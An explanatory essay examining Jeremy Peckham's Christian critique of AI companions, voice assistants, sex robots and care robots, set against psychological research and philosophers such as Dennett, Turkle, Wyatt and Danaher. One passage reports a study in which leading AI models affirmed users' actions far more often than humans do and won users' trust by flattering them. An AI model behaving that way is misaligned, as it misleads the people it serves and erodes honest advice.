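# Jeremy Peckham's critique of AI companions, social robots and simulated relationships

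## Who Peckham is and the standard he judges by

Jeremy Peckham is a British technology entrepreneur and evangelical Christian who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence. In his book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* and later articles, he criticises machines that imitate people. These include digital assistants such as Alexa, robots with faces and voices, and AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Peckham thinks these machines appear to relate to people but don't, and that people who rely on them get worse at dealing with each other. He judges them by the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image, though much of his argument doesn't depend on it.

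### From building dialogue systems to criticising them

Peckham began as a government scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment and then moved to Logica, a software and systems company, according to *Jeremy Peckham*, a speaker biography from FOCLOnline. At Logica he directed SUNDIAL (Speech Understanding and Dialogue), a five-year European research project costing about €20 million.

The project aimed to build a computer that people could phone and talk to. In a 1991 overview, *Speech Understanding and Dialogue over the telephone*, Peckham listed partners in five countries and 170 man-years of work. Callers would ask about flights or trains in ordinary sentences, in English, French, German or Italian, with a vocabulary of one or two thousand words. One module turned the sound into candidate words and another parsed them. A dialogue manager kept a history of the conversation, predicted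 what the caller might say next and worked out what a word like "it" referred to. The system then composed a reply and spoke it. The team wanted it to cope with hesitations, coughs, turn-taking and changes of subject. To learn what callers would need, the researchers ran "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which a person played the computer while test subjects made enquiries.

Peckham (1993), in *A new generation of spoken dialogue systems*, reported that the English flight system completed 96% of transactions with untrained speakers over a local exchange. It did less well on long-distance calls from the public.

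In 1993 Peckham founded his first company through a management buy-out, using technology from Logica, and in 1996 he listed it on the London Stock Exchange. The company was evidently Vocalis, which Tech Monitor described as a 1993 buy-out of Logica's Voice Systems Division. One of its products was an automatic switchboard that asked callers who they were and who they wanted to speak to.

Peckham served for many years as a deacon and elder at Eden Baptist Church in Cambridge, and he set up a charity that trains pastors in rural Kenya. More recently he became a commissioner of the AI Faith & Civil Society Commission, an international group of religious and civic leaders (Religious Freedom & Business Foundation, 2025). The National (2023) quoted him at the commission's launch. His paper *An AI Harms and Governance Framework for Trustworthy AI* (Peckham, 2024) offers engineers more precise definitions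 for assessing AI systems.

Peckham built conversational machines before he criticised them, so he knows at first hand that engineers deliberately design turn-taking and graceful recovery from misunderstandings. This gives him more authority on how the illusion is made than on what it does to people, which is a question for psychologists. SUNDIAL also differed greatly from a companion chatbot, because the call ended once the caller had the arrival time, and the team made brevity a requirement for spoken output.

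### The 2021 book

The Christian publisher IVP released Peckham's *Masters or Slaves?* in January 2021. The title refers to whether people will remain in charge of what they have made or come to serve it. Eddy Wu (2021) summarizes the book chapter by chapter in a review in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. Peckham opens with a fictional family waking up in a house full of computers, sketches the history of AI, and considers whether technology is morally neutral. He sets out the image of God in chapter 4. Chapters 5 to 10 each cover one area where Peckham thinks AI threatens that image, with chapter 6 devoted to chatbots and digital assistants. The book closes with a Christian response and a manifesto. Wu considers Peckham's technical background a strength but wishes the book had more philosophy about what AI is.

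Relationships are therefore one of six concerns, and Peckham analyses them in the same way as surveillance or unemployment. His theology explains why he thinks the six belong together.

### The image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, God says "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness". The idea is central to both Jewish and Christian thought. The host of Sinai and Synapses' *The Image of God in the Age of AI* remarks that any rabbi, priest or minister asked about AI will probably mention the phrase within five minutes. Its meaning is less settled, and Peckham (2023) works through three readings in *Made in His image*.

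On the ontological reading, which concerns what a human being is, people resemble God by sharing some of his attributes. God has no physical form, so the likeness cannot be physical. Tertullian, an early Christian writer, found it in free will, and Augustine found it in memory, intelligence and will. Peckham stresses moral freedom and the ability to reason. He adds that human sin has tarnished the likeness without destroying it, since Genesis still refers to the image after Adam and Eve have disobeyed.

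The functional reading concerns what people are for. Its supporters translate the verse as "let us make humanity *as* our image" and connect it with the next words, which give humans dominion over other creatures. Ancient kings put up statues to remind their subjects who ruled, and on this view humans similarly represent God in the world, with work to do on his behalf.

The relational reading starts from the plural "us". Christians believe that God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit, in relationship before anyone else existed, so being in his image means being made to love God and other people.

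Peckham does not choose between the functional, ontological and relational readings of what it means to be made in God's image. The functional reading makes humans God's deputies, and a deputy must be like God to represent him well, so it presupposes the likeness that the ontological reading describes. Love is part of that likeness, and Peckham writes that love "requires freedom to choose to love, or it's not love at all". If a machine lacks that freedom, its responses to a user are not love, however warm the words. His case against simulated relationships therefore uses both the ontological and the relational readings. The first accounts for the freedom that love requires, and the second explains why its absence should trouble anyone.

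Some evangelicals understand the image of God differently. Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a status that God confers, whatever a person can do. This avoids a problem with defining the image by reasoning, which seems to rank a newborn or someone with dementia below a healthy adult. But technology could not lower such a status, which would leave Peckham with little to warn about. His wording mostly avoids this difficulty, because he usually says that technology diminishes our *mirroring* of the image, meaning how well we live up to it, and that can change while a person's worth stays the same.

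### Six aspects of humanness

Peckham derives six aspects of being human that technology can affect from these readings. He names them in *Living virtuously with AI chatbots* (Peckham, 2025), and they closely match the book's six chapters. The table pairs the aspects and chapters by subject, using Wu's descriptions of the chapters.

| Aspect in the 2025 paper | Chapter in the book | Peckham's worry, in Wu's account |
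|---|---|---|
| Cognition and creativity | 5 | People trust machine decisions because they think machines unbiased |
| Embodied relationships | 6 | Human-like assistants, often female, distort emotional attachment |
| Freedom and privacy | 7 | People give up liberty for convenience and safety |
| Moral agency | 8 | Responsibility drifts from people to machines such as self-driving cars |
| Dignity of work | 9 | Jobs disappear or demand more technical skill |
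| Truth and reality | 10 | Users of games and virtual reality lose the boundary between the two worlds |

Peckham never formally defines "embodied relationships", but the 2025 paper makes the meaning fairly clear. Love has to be between "real embodied humans in authentic relationships", and it has to survive "the messiness of life", since other people have needs, moods and bad days. He contrasts this with a frictionless relationship, which one party can arrange to suit themselves.

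Peckham (2024) reprinted a table from the book in *Is ChatGPT really your friend?* One side lists the marks of a true relationship, among them commitment, listening and preferring others to ourselves. The other lists reasons people may come to prefer a digital assistant: it does not answer back, is easier to deal with and does what one commands. Peckham then suggests questions for the user, such as "What am I prepared to give in relationships?"

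The word "embodied" combines two requirements, that there be a person at the other end and that the person be physically present. Peckham relies on the second in the table too, where he advises readers to prefer face-to-face contact to virtual contact and to ask themselves whether they would rather text. A phone call to a sister abroad meets only the first requirement. His objection to AI companions needs only that one, which is much easier to defend.

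### Why he thinks technology is not neutral

Peckham says he used to claim, as technologists often do, that a tool is neutral and only its use is good or bad. In a chapter that the evangelical website Christ Over All (2024) republished as *An Excerpt from Jeremy Peckham's Masters or Slaves?*, he calls the claim convenient because it absolves inventors of responsibility for what they invent.

Peckham concedes that technology is an artefact, something people make, and has no moral agency. It makes no choices, so it cannot be virtuous or wicked. But he argues that people behave differently once it exists.

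This is partly because companies design a product for a purpose and need to profit from it, and their aims shape what it does. Peckham remarks that a gun would make an effective doorstop, but that is not why anyone manufactures guns. It is also because new tools open new options, and human beings are bad at choosing among options. Designers can appeal to users' weaknesses, among which he lists greed, vanity, lust, insecurity and anger. He draws on the philosopher David Morrow, who argues, without mentioning sin, that technology can encourage short-sighted behaviour and worsen collective problems. Factory ships, for example, can empty a sea, which fishermen with rods would be unlikely to do.

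Peckham also thinks it is not enough to reply that anyone can switch a technology off. He quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who says that a single viewer can turn off the television, but television has still become what everyone talks about at work and at school. The mechanical clock similarly changed whole economies, including for people who never owned one.

In the chapter, Peckham says that an artefact has "no inherent values" but also that a gun comes "laden with the values and world view" of its makers. These claims are consistent if the values belong to the makers and are reflected in what the object is good at. On that reading, Peckham is closer to his fellow evangelicals than he sounds. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, another Christ Over All article, endorses the writer Jason Thacker's statement that technology is "amoral" but a catalyst that widens what people can pursue.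 Peckham agrees that machines bear no guilt, but he puts more weight on how a design influences people before anyone has decided to misuse it.

Peckham raises the objection that every product in a free market has a maker who wants money. He replies that a toaster is convenient and makes someone a profit, but "hardly affects what it means to be a human being", unlike convenient products that their makers designed to exploit users' vulnerabilities. He counts digital assistants among these, and mentions Google Duplex, a project for software that makes appointments on a person's behalf. He says that the more people become addicted to their assistants, the more the companies earn from advertisers.

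The toaster example helps Peckham's case, but it also shows how much he still has to prove. If a toaster is unobjectionable, then neither profit nor convenience makes a product wrong, and his objection depends on the claim that a given product exploits weakness. That is a factual claim about each product, and Peckham cites no study for it in the case of assistants. The argument from advertising also does not carry over directly to, say, a robot that a care home buys outright.

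### Helps or hinders

Peckham wants his readers to make a habit of judging a technology by "whether it helps or hinders our walk with God, our relationships with others" and their wish to become more like Christ. In the 2024 article he shortens this to two questions, what a technology does for us and what it does to us. By 2025 he frames the standard in terms of virtue and vice, the good and bad traits that people form by habit. If someone saves time by asking a chatbot to write a prayer, Peckham would want to know whether sloth prompted the request. He also sees a risk of idolatry, which he defines as valuing anything more than God.

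The test permits some uses of AI. In *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, an article for Christ Over All, Peckham describes a spectrum of risk. He considers facial recognition harmless for unlocking a phone but not for mass surveillance by the state. He approves of surgical robots, mine clearance and fraud detection because they extend what people can do without replacing them. Machines that imitate a person fail the test because, almost by definition, they replace people.

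The test is harder to apply when a technology both helps and harms the same person, and Peckham gives no method for weighing the good against the harm. The clock, for example, made the West more productive but left it with less of the attention to relationships that he found in Africa. He says only that the answer may lie in a balance that honours God.

Readers who don't share Peckham's faith can accept more of his standard than its vocabulary suggests, because they can value truthfulness, privacy, satisfying work and mutual friendship without relying on scripture. Winner and Morrow make their arguments about technology without theology. Peckham takes the idea that smartphones "downgrade" humanity from Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which reaches similar conclusions on secular grounds. Its *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human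 in the Age of AI* blames business models that put engagement before wellbeing, and names "the erosion of what makes us human" as the common thread.

In the 2025 paper, Peckham says that even the most advanced AI lacks agency because it is an artefact and so a different kind of thing from a human being. On this view, no gain in capability could give an AI agency. Someone who believes that minds arise from physical processes may agree that today's chatbots lack agency, but will not agree that being manufactured rules it out permanently. Peckham recognises this in the 2023 article, where he says that a naturalist may reasonably expect a conscious machine one day.

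Peckham's standard also includes a duty to reflect God, which only a believer can take on. This duty matters most when there is no evidence of harm. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, feels better for it, and sees his friends as often as before. Peckham's test gives no clear reason to object unless one accepts its religious premises, from which he can still say that the man is offering an artefact something that God made him to share with persons.

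## Why people respond to machines as if they were persons

Peckham's objection to machines that imitate people depends on his claim that most of us respond to them roughly as we would to another human being. A machine can draw someone into a false relationship only if that person responds to it in this way.

### From a human voice to moral concern

Peckham's explanation begins with the machine's human features, such as a voice, a name, a gender or simply fluent conversation. In his 2023 article *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, he writes that human relationships are "the only framework that we have" for dealing with such artefacts. He thinks people therefore treat the machine as human, trust what it tells them and grow attached to it. Some come to believe they owe it moral consideration.

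The book's main example is digital assistants, which often have female personas. According to Wu, Peckham fears that users will even come to believe, mistakenly, that they owe these artefacts ethical treatment. In his table on relationships, Peckham also lists "gender stereotyping" as an effect of assistants and prompts users to ask how they view women. He seems to be thinking of someone who gives orders to a compliant female voice all day and carries the habit over to real women.

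Peckham also blames the way people talk about AI. In *Chat GPT* (2023), he complains that industry leaders speak loosely of machines that think or are conscious. He mentions a United Nations press conference in July 2023 at which humanoid robots took questions. He says the developers had trained the robots to give the right answers to the expected questions.

Google Duplex, the appointment-booking software, fits this account less well. In his chapter on neutrality, Peckham doesn't discuss how it sounds. Someone who buys an Alexa also knows it is a machine, but a restaurant worker who takes a booking from Duplex may not. An announcement at the start of the call would correct the worker's mistake, whereas Peckham thinks people take a machine for a person even after being told what it is.

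Peckham's best examples are two Google employees who knew they were talking to a program. Blake Lemoine, whose job was to test one of the company's chatbots, suggested to senior managers that it might be sentient. He said that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in *The Economist* that during his conversations with LaMDA, Google's conversational system, he "felt the ground shift" under his feet and increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent.

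These cases differ more than Peckham allows. Lemoine thought he had met a person ("I know a person when I talk to it"). Agüera y Arcas described an impression of intelligence and also argued that neural networks were moving towards consciousness. That argument may be wrong, but making it is different from being deceived by a friendly voice. Peckham treats both men as examples of an illusion because he already believes AI will never be conscious.

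In 2023 Peckham wrote that his biggest concern was not that algorithms are or will become clever, but "that we perceive that they are". He means that the harm comes from the user's response, so even a fairly crude system can cause it. His argument is therefore less vulnerable to progress in AI than a claim about what machines can't do. But "clever" is the wrong word for what worries him, because someone who thinks a current chatbot is clever at programming is right. His argument depends on people also thinking that the machine understands or cares about them, which doesn't follow from its being good at programming.

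### Dennett's intentional stance

In his 2025 paper, Peckham looks to the late philosopher Daniel Dennett for an explanation. Dennett's "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what something will do. You assume it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Nobody playing against a chess program could predict its next move from the code or the currents in the chip during the game, though this is possible in principle. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to keep its queen, has noticed the threat from the bishop and will therefore move the queen. This usually works, and it doesn't require the player to like the program or feel sorry for it when it loses.

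Peckham says Dennett's intentional stance "helps to explain why we treat chatbots that mimic a human behaviour" as human. It helps explain why users say that a chatbot "thinks" the train leaves at nine, but not why anyone would confide in a chatbot or miss it, because Dennett's chess player attributes beliefs to the computer for a practical purpose and can stop when the game ends.

Dennett also didn't regard the stance as a mistake. He held that if treating a system as a believer reliably predicts its behaviour, no deeper fact could show that it isn't one. Peckham borrows Dennett's description of the stance but can't accept this view of minds, since he thinks an artefact differs in kind from a person however it behaves.

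### Responding socially

Psychologists offer Peckham better support. *All Too Human*, by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), summarises a theory of anthropomorphism that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007. According to the theory, people know more about humans than about anything else, so when they guess what a non-human thing is like, that knowledge comes to mind first and skews the guess. This is close to Peckham's "only framework", although saying that people are biased towards one model is a weaker claim than saying they have no other.

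The theory also involves motives. People want to make sense of things they can't predict, and they want company. Eyssel and Reich (2013) made some participants more aware of their loneliness and found that they saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like than other participants did. So the response depends on the user as well as the machine, which Peckham tends to obscure by making general statements about "we".

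In classic experiments in 1994, before digital assistants existed, Nass, Steuer and Tauber found that people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and readily perceived them as agents, although they knew the computers were not human. Later research similarly indicates that users apply stereotypes about women to voice assistants with female-sounding voices. This supports Peckham's critique of female personas, but stereotyping a machine does not necessarily change how people treat women.

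The claim that people respond socially to machines is therefore the best supported part of Peckham's account. But the same experiments count against his description of these people as fooled, because they were polite to the computer even though they knew it was a machine.

They also don't show that people respond to every machine in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues cite newer studies in which people adjusted how sociable they were to the human features of the particular machine. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (2021), the Oxford education researchers Festerling and Siraj review the research with children and voice assistants in mind. They suggest that anthropomorphism itself may change as people's experience of what is human changes, especially for children who grow up with Alexa.

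Their reason is that a voice assistant is unlike the toys and robots in most earlier experiments. A child grows out of a toy and rarely sees adults talking to one. Alexa seems to be in several rooms at once, draws on the internet and answers the parents too. A child who grows up with one might come to think of voice assistants as a separate category with its own etiquette. This is speculative, but so is Peckham's assumption that people will go on fitting every talking machine into the human category, though his assumption is more plausible for adults who first used a chatbot in 2022.

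Designers would find it hard to prevent the social response altogether. Even if a company dropped the female name and the typing icon, its chatbot would still sound like a person. In *Children and AI* (2026), Peckham says that we are "wired" to respond to natural language as if it came from a human being. Festerling and Siraj quote a similar remark by Nass and Brave about voices. Akbulut and colleagues add that language is itself a human cue, and that chatbots pick up many others from the human writing in their training data without anyone programming them in.

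Adding human features doesn't always strengthen the effect. A robot that looks almost human can seem eerie, and human-like robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and reluctant to share important information. Peckham's account suggests that people would trust these robots more.

### Believing that a machine has a mind

People can easily be polite to a computer without holding any view about its inner life. Researchers have to ask people what they believe, and several have asked children.

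In *The Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) compared what 127 children aged four to eleven (average age seven and a half) believed about Alexa and Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with what they believed about Nao, a humanoid robot. Flanagan recruited families at a science museum, according to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences article *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*. The children watched a 20-second clip of each device and then answered questions about it.

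The children thought that neither Alexa nor Roomba would feel a pinch or be ticklish. But they rated Alexa much more highly than Roomba on being able to think and on getting upset when someone is mean to it. Flanagan attributes the difference to Alexa's ability to communicate in words. That is plausible, and Peckham would predict it, but the devices also differ in other ways, such as Alexa answering questions while Roomba cleans floors. An experiment that gave the same device a voice for some children and not for others would isolate the cause better.

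The children's answers were also selective. A child who took Alexa for a person would presumably expect it to feel a pinch. Festerling and Siraj likewise conclude from earlier studies that children's anthropomorphism is more than naive confusion. Young children pretend that toys are human while knowing they aren't.

After Peckham gave a talk at Reading School, a boy asked him, "Does AI have a personality because it's always happy to see me?" Peckham takes the question as a sign of the illusion that a machine is a person. It also shows that the boy had noticed something odd about the chatbot always seeming happy and wanted an adult to explain it.

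It is unsettled whether people believe a machine has a mind before they respond to it socially, or whether the belief develops separately. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) proposes that users who perceive human-like experience in an AI then apply the same mental habits to it that they use with people. If so, explaining what a chatbot is might weaken the response. The 1994 experiments suggest it wouldn't, because their participants did not need that belief to respond socially. Peckham's view that telling people makes little difference fits this older finding better. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) says that people automatically tend to see these technologies as social agents, and that they have recently begun to attribute consciousness to AI as well.

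### Trust, attachment and preference

There is good evidence that human-like features can increase people's trust in machines. Akbulut and colleagues report that people liked and trusted robots more when they had human-like bodies, across a wide range of studies, and placed more emotional trust in assistants with realistic voices than in those with synthetic ones. Some users who felt close to their assistant were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. Festerling and Siraj found similar results for attachment. Much of this work concerns robots and voice assistants far less fluent than today's chatbots, so it may well understate the effect.

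People may trust a machine because it seems human, but they may also trust it because it seems unlike a human. Peckham fears, for example, that people trust an AI's decision because they think it is unbiased. He therefore can't treat trust alone as a sign that someone has mistaken a machine for a person.

Peckham cites a 2025 study in which Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans do. Participants rated the flattering models as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again.

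This matters for Peckham's fear that people will come to prefer machines. The attractions of a digital assistant in his table, such as not answering back, are ways it differs from a friend. If users responded to it exactly as they do to people, they would have no reason to prefer it. The preference seems to need both a machine human enough to be worth talking to and a user who knows, at some level, that it won't behave like a human. The title of a 2025 study, *She's Like a Person but Better*, describes this combination. The study surveyed 204 heavy chatbot users and interviewed 30, so it can't show how common the attitude is among people in general.

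Peckham also cites a Vodafone survey of children aged 11 to 16. A third had shared something with a chatbot that they wouldn't tell their parents, teachers or friends. Many children turned to chatbots because it felt safer than talking to a person. They preferred chatbots for this one purpose, which a diary might have served just as well. That doesn't mean they preferred chatbots to friends in general, and even this narrower preference is much less well supported than the claim that people are polite to computers or trust a realistic voice.

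People can also become attached to a machine without believing anything false about it. John Wyatt, in a 2020 Cambridge Papers essay on simulated relationships that Peckham draws on, quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle: "we are poised to attach to the inanimate without prejudice". She complains that people don't seem to care whether the machine understands them. If she is right, telling users that a chatbot has no feelings would do little to protect them, because many already know. Peckham would do better to follow Turkle here than to say that machines fool people.

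### Thinking that machines deserve moral treatment

Peckham's last worry is that people will feel obligations to machines. Festerling and Siraj cite some evidence of such feelings from an experiment in which an assistant could make people who insulted it feel guilty by replying sympathetically.

The Duke children's answers, however, don't support the idea that moral concern comes from seeing a mind in the machine. They said it was wrong to hit or yell at Alexa, and said the same of Roomba, which they didn't think had thoughts or feelings. One ten-year-old told the researchers that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said the robot would "feel really sad". Flanagan told the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences that children may object to hitting these devices because they are somebody's property. Older children also disapproved of attacks on the devices, but slightly less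 than younger children did.

For adults, Peckham relies on Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business. According to Peckham, Suleyman thinks that companies will soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, and that many people will believe it is conscious and demand welfare protections and rights for it. Suleyman concludes that "we must build AI for people; not to be a person". He and Peckham agree about what companies should avoid, though Suleyman's argument doesn't depend on theology. But Suleyman is forecasting public opinion, and a child's reluctance to shout at Alexa is weak evidence for that forecast. Saying that such demands rest on an illusion also assumes that the machine isn't conscious, which no study of how people respond to machines can establish.

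## Sex robots, care robots and what a relationship requires

People can grow attached to a machine while knowing what it is, so a mistaken belief can't be the only thing wrong with the attachment. Peckham gives his other objections in *Sex Robots and Digital Assistants*, an extract from his book that his publisher, IVP, put online. It discusses sex dolls and then, rather abruptly, the care of old people.

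### Harmony

Harmony is a sex doll with added AI. It tells jokes, names its favourite films and remembers what its owner has told it. When asked about its dream, it replies that it wants to "become the girl you have always dreamed about". Some such dolls cost tens of thousands of dollars and have touch sensors and heaters. The Common Reader describes current products as dolls with AI heads. It cites the philosopher John Danaher's definition of a sex robot as an artificial entity for sexual use with a humanoid form, human-like movement and behaviour, and some degree of AI. By that definition, Harmony is somewhere between a doll and a robot.

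Peckham quotes a sex doll manufacturer who says that customers have married their dolls, and that some told the company a doll had saved their life after a spouse died or a relationship ended. Peckham answers that these robots, however lifelike, aren't real. This reply is weak because a doll could keep a bereaved man alive without being real. He could have said instead that a seller's stories about grateful customers are poor evidence.

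Peckham has three objections of his own. He believes that sex belongs in marriage, where it expresses mutual love, respect and empathy, and that simulating it "goes against the natural order and is an affront to God". No study could confirm or refute this belief. The objection also has little to do with machines in particular, since a one-night stand between two people fails the same standard.

He also rejects the defence that a sex robot harms nobody. He says it harms the user and "damages his or her humanity". He doesn't say whether he means that owners become lonelier or less able to live with a partner, or that they reflect the image of God less well. Researchers could test the first claim by following buyers for a few years. The second repeats the religious objection in other words.

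His remaining worry is that men who get used to "a subservient artefact that doesn't feel anything" may treat real women differently. Peckham presents this only as a possibility, and the claim doesn't depend on theology. Kathleen Richardson, a radical feminist philosopher who co-founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, predicts "irrevocable harm" in her book *Sex Robots: The End of Love*. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, reviewed the book favourably, but the reviewer blamed human depravity rather than the patriarchal system that Richardson says treats women as property.

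Either explanation makes the claim harder to test. If the men who buy the robots already want to dominate women, owners might well show worse attitudes to women in a survey even if the robots had not changed anyone's attitudes. Researchers would need to measure buyers' attitudes before and after the purchase.

Very little research was available when Peckham wrote. Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020), in *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, searched the literature from 1993 to 2019 and found 98 publications on sex robots, 32 of them peer reviewed, and 29 on sex dolls, 17 of them peer reviewed. Another review, *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots*, reported no scientific evidence of therapeutic benefits, which weakens the manufacturer's case. *Sex Doll Ownership* found that earlier papers typically reported no empirical evidence about owning dolls but still called for restricting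 sales until some existed. So neither the manufacturer nor Peckham had good evidence about what these products do to people. That lack of evidence can justify caution, but Peckham states as fact that the robot "harms the individual".

Defenders of sex robots often point to people who have no partner and little prospect of one, such as prisoners or some people with disabilities. In the Cambridge Papers essay *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*, Wyatt (2019) calls this a "good enough" argument, which holds that sex with a machine may be worse than sex with a loving partner but is better than none. He finds the same argument behind the use of robots in care homes, where staff are scarce.

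### Peckham's mother and the robot

Peckham's examples of care robots are Pepper, which he says can recognise emotions, and Robear, which lifts patients. He says neither looks anything like a human, but Pepper is a humanoid with a head and arms. He is more hesitant about care robots than about sex robots. He admits that automation in healthcare has not produced anything like the evidence of harm that exists for social media, and he leaves most of his questions unanswered.

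The most important of them comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who asks "what happens to our moral character and our virtues" as people get more chances to hand the care of others to robots. She fears that as the robots improve, families will feel less guilty about this, and may even come to think it is the best way to look after someone they love. Peckham raises her question about Paro, a robot baby seal that many people with dementia adore, and extends it to nursing. Vallor's concern is the risk to the carer, so it would remain even if robots made every patient happier.

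Peckham describes how care staff will not help his mother out of her chair at home without mechanical assistance and at least two carers. A robot might manage the lift, he says, but she really wants an empathetic carer or relative who will talk to her and give her confidence while she struggles to get up. He calls the first kind of help functional and the second compassionate. He fears he might become the sort of son who is satisfied because a robot is getting his mother to the toilet.

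Peckham's example is moving, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. His mother's carers already depend on equipment, and he doesn't suggest that it has made them cold. Lifting and talking are separate jobs, so if a robot did the lifting, one of the two carers could sit and talk to her, or the agency could send nobody. The outcome depends on budgets and managers at least as much as on the robot. Other people might also prefer a machine to a stranger for help using the toilet.

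Peckham's answer to the budget problem is to pay more for healthcare and to train and employ more people. Wyatt, a retired professor of neonatal paediatrics, agrees. He argues that plenty of people could do the work, and that the shortage partly reflects how little society pays and respects carers. Neither estimates the cost, so "good enough" may still describe what a particular care home can afford this year. But they are right that the shortage is partly a political choice, and that a robot can make it easier to leave wages as they are.

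### What the Paro trials measured

Paro is the care robot with the most research behind it. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), a cluster-randomised trial, assigned six facilities with 85 participants with dementia to either one or three sessions a week for a month, without health professionals running them. In the three-session group, caregiver burden scores fell by 3.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Symptom severity fell by 1.98 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 4.10 to a rise of 0.15, so this could be chance. The researchers attribute the inconclusive result to the small sample. Both groups had Paro, so the trial compares more sessions with fewer and can't show how people would have done without it.

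The drop in burden bears directly on Vallor's question, though it could support either side. A carer with less to cope with may have more patience for the person she looks after, or she may have started leaving that person with the robot seal. The questionnaire would record a lower burden in both cases.

Other trials have compared Paro with something else:

- Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent time with a research assistant. As the title reports, pain and agitation scores fell with Paro. A fall alone doesn't show that the seal did better than the human visitor, which is the comparison Peckham would care about.
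- The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes an Australian trial with nine people in a Paro group and nine in a reading group. Quality of life and pleasure improved with Paro after five weeks.
- The same meta-analysis includes a 12-week trial in New Zealand with 17 people in each group, where the alternative was crafts, films or bingo. Quality of life showed no main effect, and loneliness and depression fell slightly. Residents also touched and talked to Paro more than they did the resident dog.

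*Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review of assistive devices, counts seven studies in which Paro had significant effects on well-being. In two others, patients needed less medication for symptoms such as anxiety. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers advised against using Paro with very agitated patients.

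The trials make it likely that Paro does some patients a modest amount of good, and Peckham doesn't deny that it comforts them. To test his fears, researchers would have to measure how often relatives visit after a home buys a Paro and how long staff spend talking to residents, which is feasible. Such measurements could not establish his further claim that letting go of love is "an affront to God".

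### Wyatt on what relationships are for

Wyatt retells a scene from Sherry Turkle's first-hand research on robots for the elderly. Miriam, who lives in a care facility, is depressed after trouble with her son. She decides that the robot, Paro, is depressed too, strokes it and tells it, "It's tough out there." Paro turns its head and purrs. Miriam felt better, so the session would count as a success in a trial, but Turkle comments that Miriam was in fact alone.

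Wyatt explains the disagreement by asking what relationships are for. He suggests, while admitting that he may be oversimplifying, that many young technologists assume relationships exist to meet one's own emotional needs and produce good feelings. If they were right, a machine that reliably produced those feelings would be an effective substitute for a person, and nobody could object to it.

He thinks it is false because the best human relationships are self-giving. His models are Christ, who came to serve, and the prayer of St Francis, in which the speaker asks to console rather than to be consoled. To show this kind of compassion, a person must be free to withhold it and must share the other's condition. A machine "cannot know what it means to suffer", so Wyatt calls its compassion inauthentic, even when its makers mean well. As a paediatrician he cared for parents whose children were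 dying, and he came to think that the essence of the work was to tell them, in words and actions, "I am a human being like you".

In his 2025 paper, Peckham quotes Wyatt's phrase "shallow and instrumentalised understanding of relationships" in a slightly different sense. Wyatt used it to describe an idea he sees behind companion machines, while Peckham applies it to love for a digital artefact, as though everyone who becomes fond of a machine must be using it.

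Miriam's case shows that selfishness can't be the whole complaint against simulated relationships. When she told Paro that life was hard, she was consoling it, as St Francis prayed to be able to do, not trying to get anything out of it. The problem was that Paro couldn't be consoled. The better complaint is that nobody is there to receive what the user gives, or to mean what the machine says.

Peckham judges both Harmony and the robot that lifts his mother by the standard of mutual love and empathy between embodied persons, but he applies it less strictly to care. A husband and wife should love each other, while his mother needs a carer who is a person and feels kindness towards her. She doesn't have to love the carer back.

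### Danaher's case for robot lovers

Danaher (2018) thinks a robot could meet even the stricter standard. In *Embracing the robot*, he first grants most of the case against this view. The owner controls the robot, and a company probably records what they do together. Philosophers have also long held that a meaningful relationship needs commitment from both parties, and a robot might only perform love.

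Danaher answers with a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which he sets out at more length in *Sexuality*. Nobody can observe another person's feelings, so a wife can conclude that her husband loves her only from what he says and does over the years. If his behaviour is enough to justify her belief, the same behaviour from a robot should justify the same belief, and asking for more from the robot would be a double standard.

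Danaher tests this by imagining that you learn your devoted spouse is an alien with a different biology, who goes on behaving exactly as before. He thinks you would have no reason to doubt the relationship, so what a lover is made of can't be what matters. Critics compare a robot to an actor hired to play a lover. Danaher replies that discovering the actor's contract would shake us because we would expect other behaviour to contradict the performance, such as unkind remarks off duty.

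He also considers the objection that a programmed lover never chose you. He says humans are arguably programmed too, by evolution and upbringing, and people speak of falling in love rather than deciding to. Partners in arranged marriages often grow to love each other. Engineers increasingly build machines that learn their responses instead of following fixed instructions, which makes the machines more like humans in this respect.

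This is a serious challenge to Peckham, who also has to judge from behaviour whether his friends care about him. But Danaher moves too quickly from how we find out about love to what love is when he writes that if a robot appears to love you, "that's all it takes". Behaviour may be our only evidence of a feeling, but it isn't the feeling itself, and it is weaker evidence when someone has manufactured it. The only obvious explanation for the alien's devoted behaviour is that the alien is devoted, whereas a company that sells dolls made Harmony say that it wants to be a good partner. This reply needs no theology, and it would have served Peckham better than saying that the robots aren't real.

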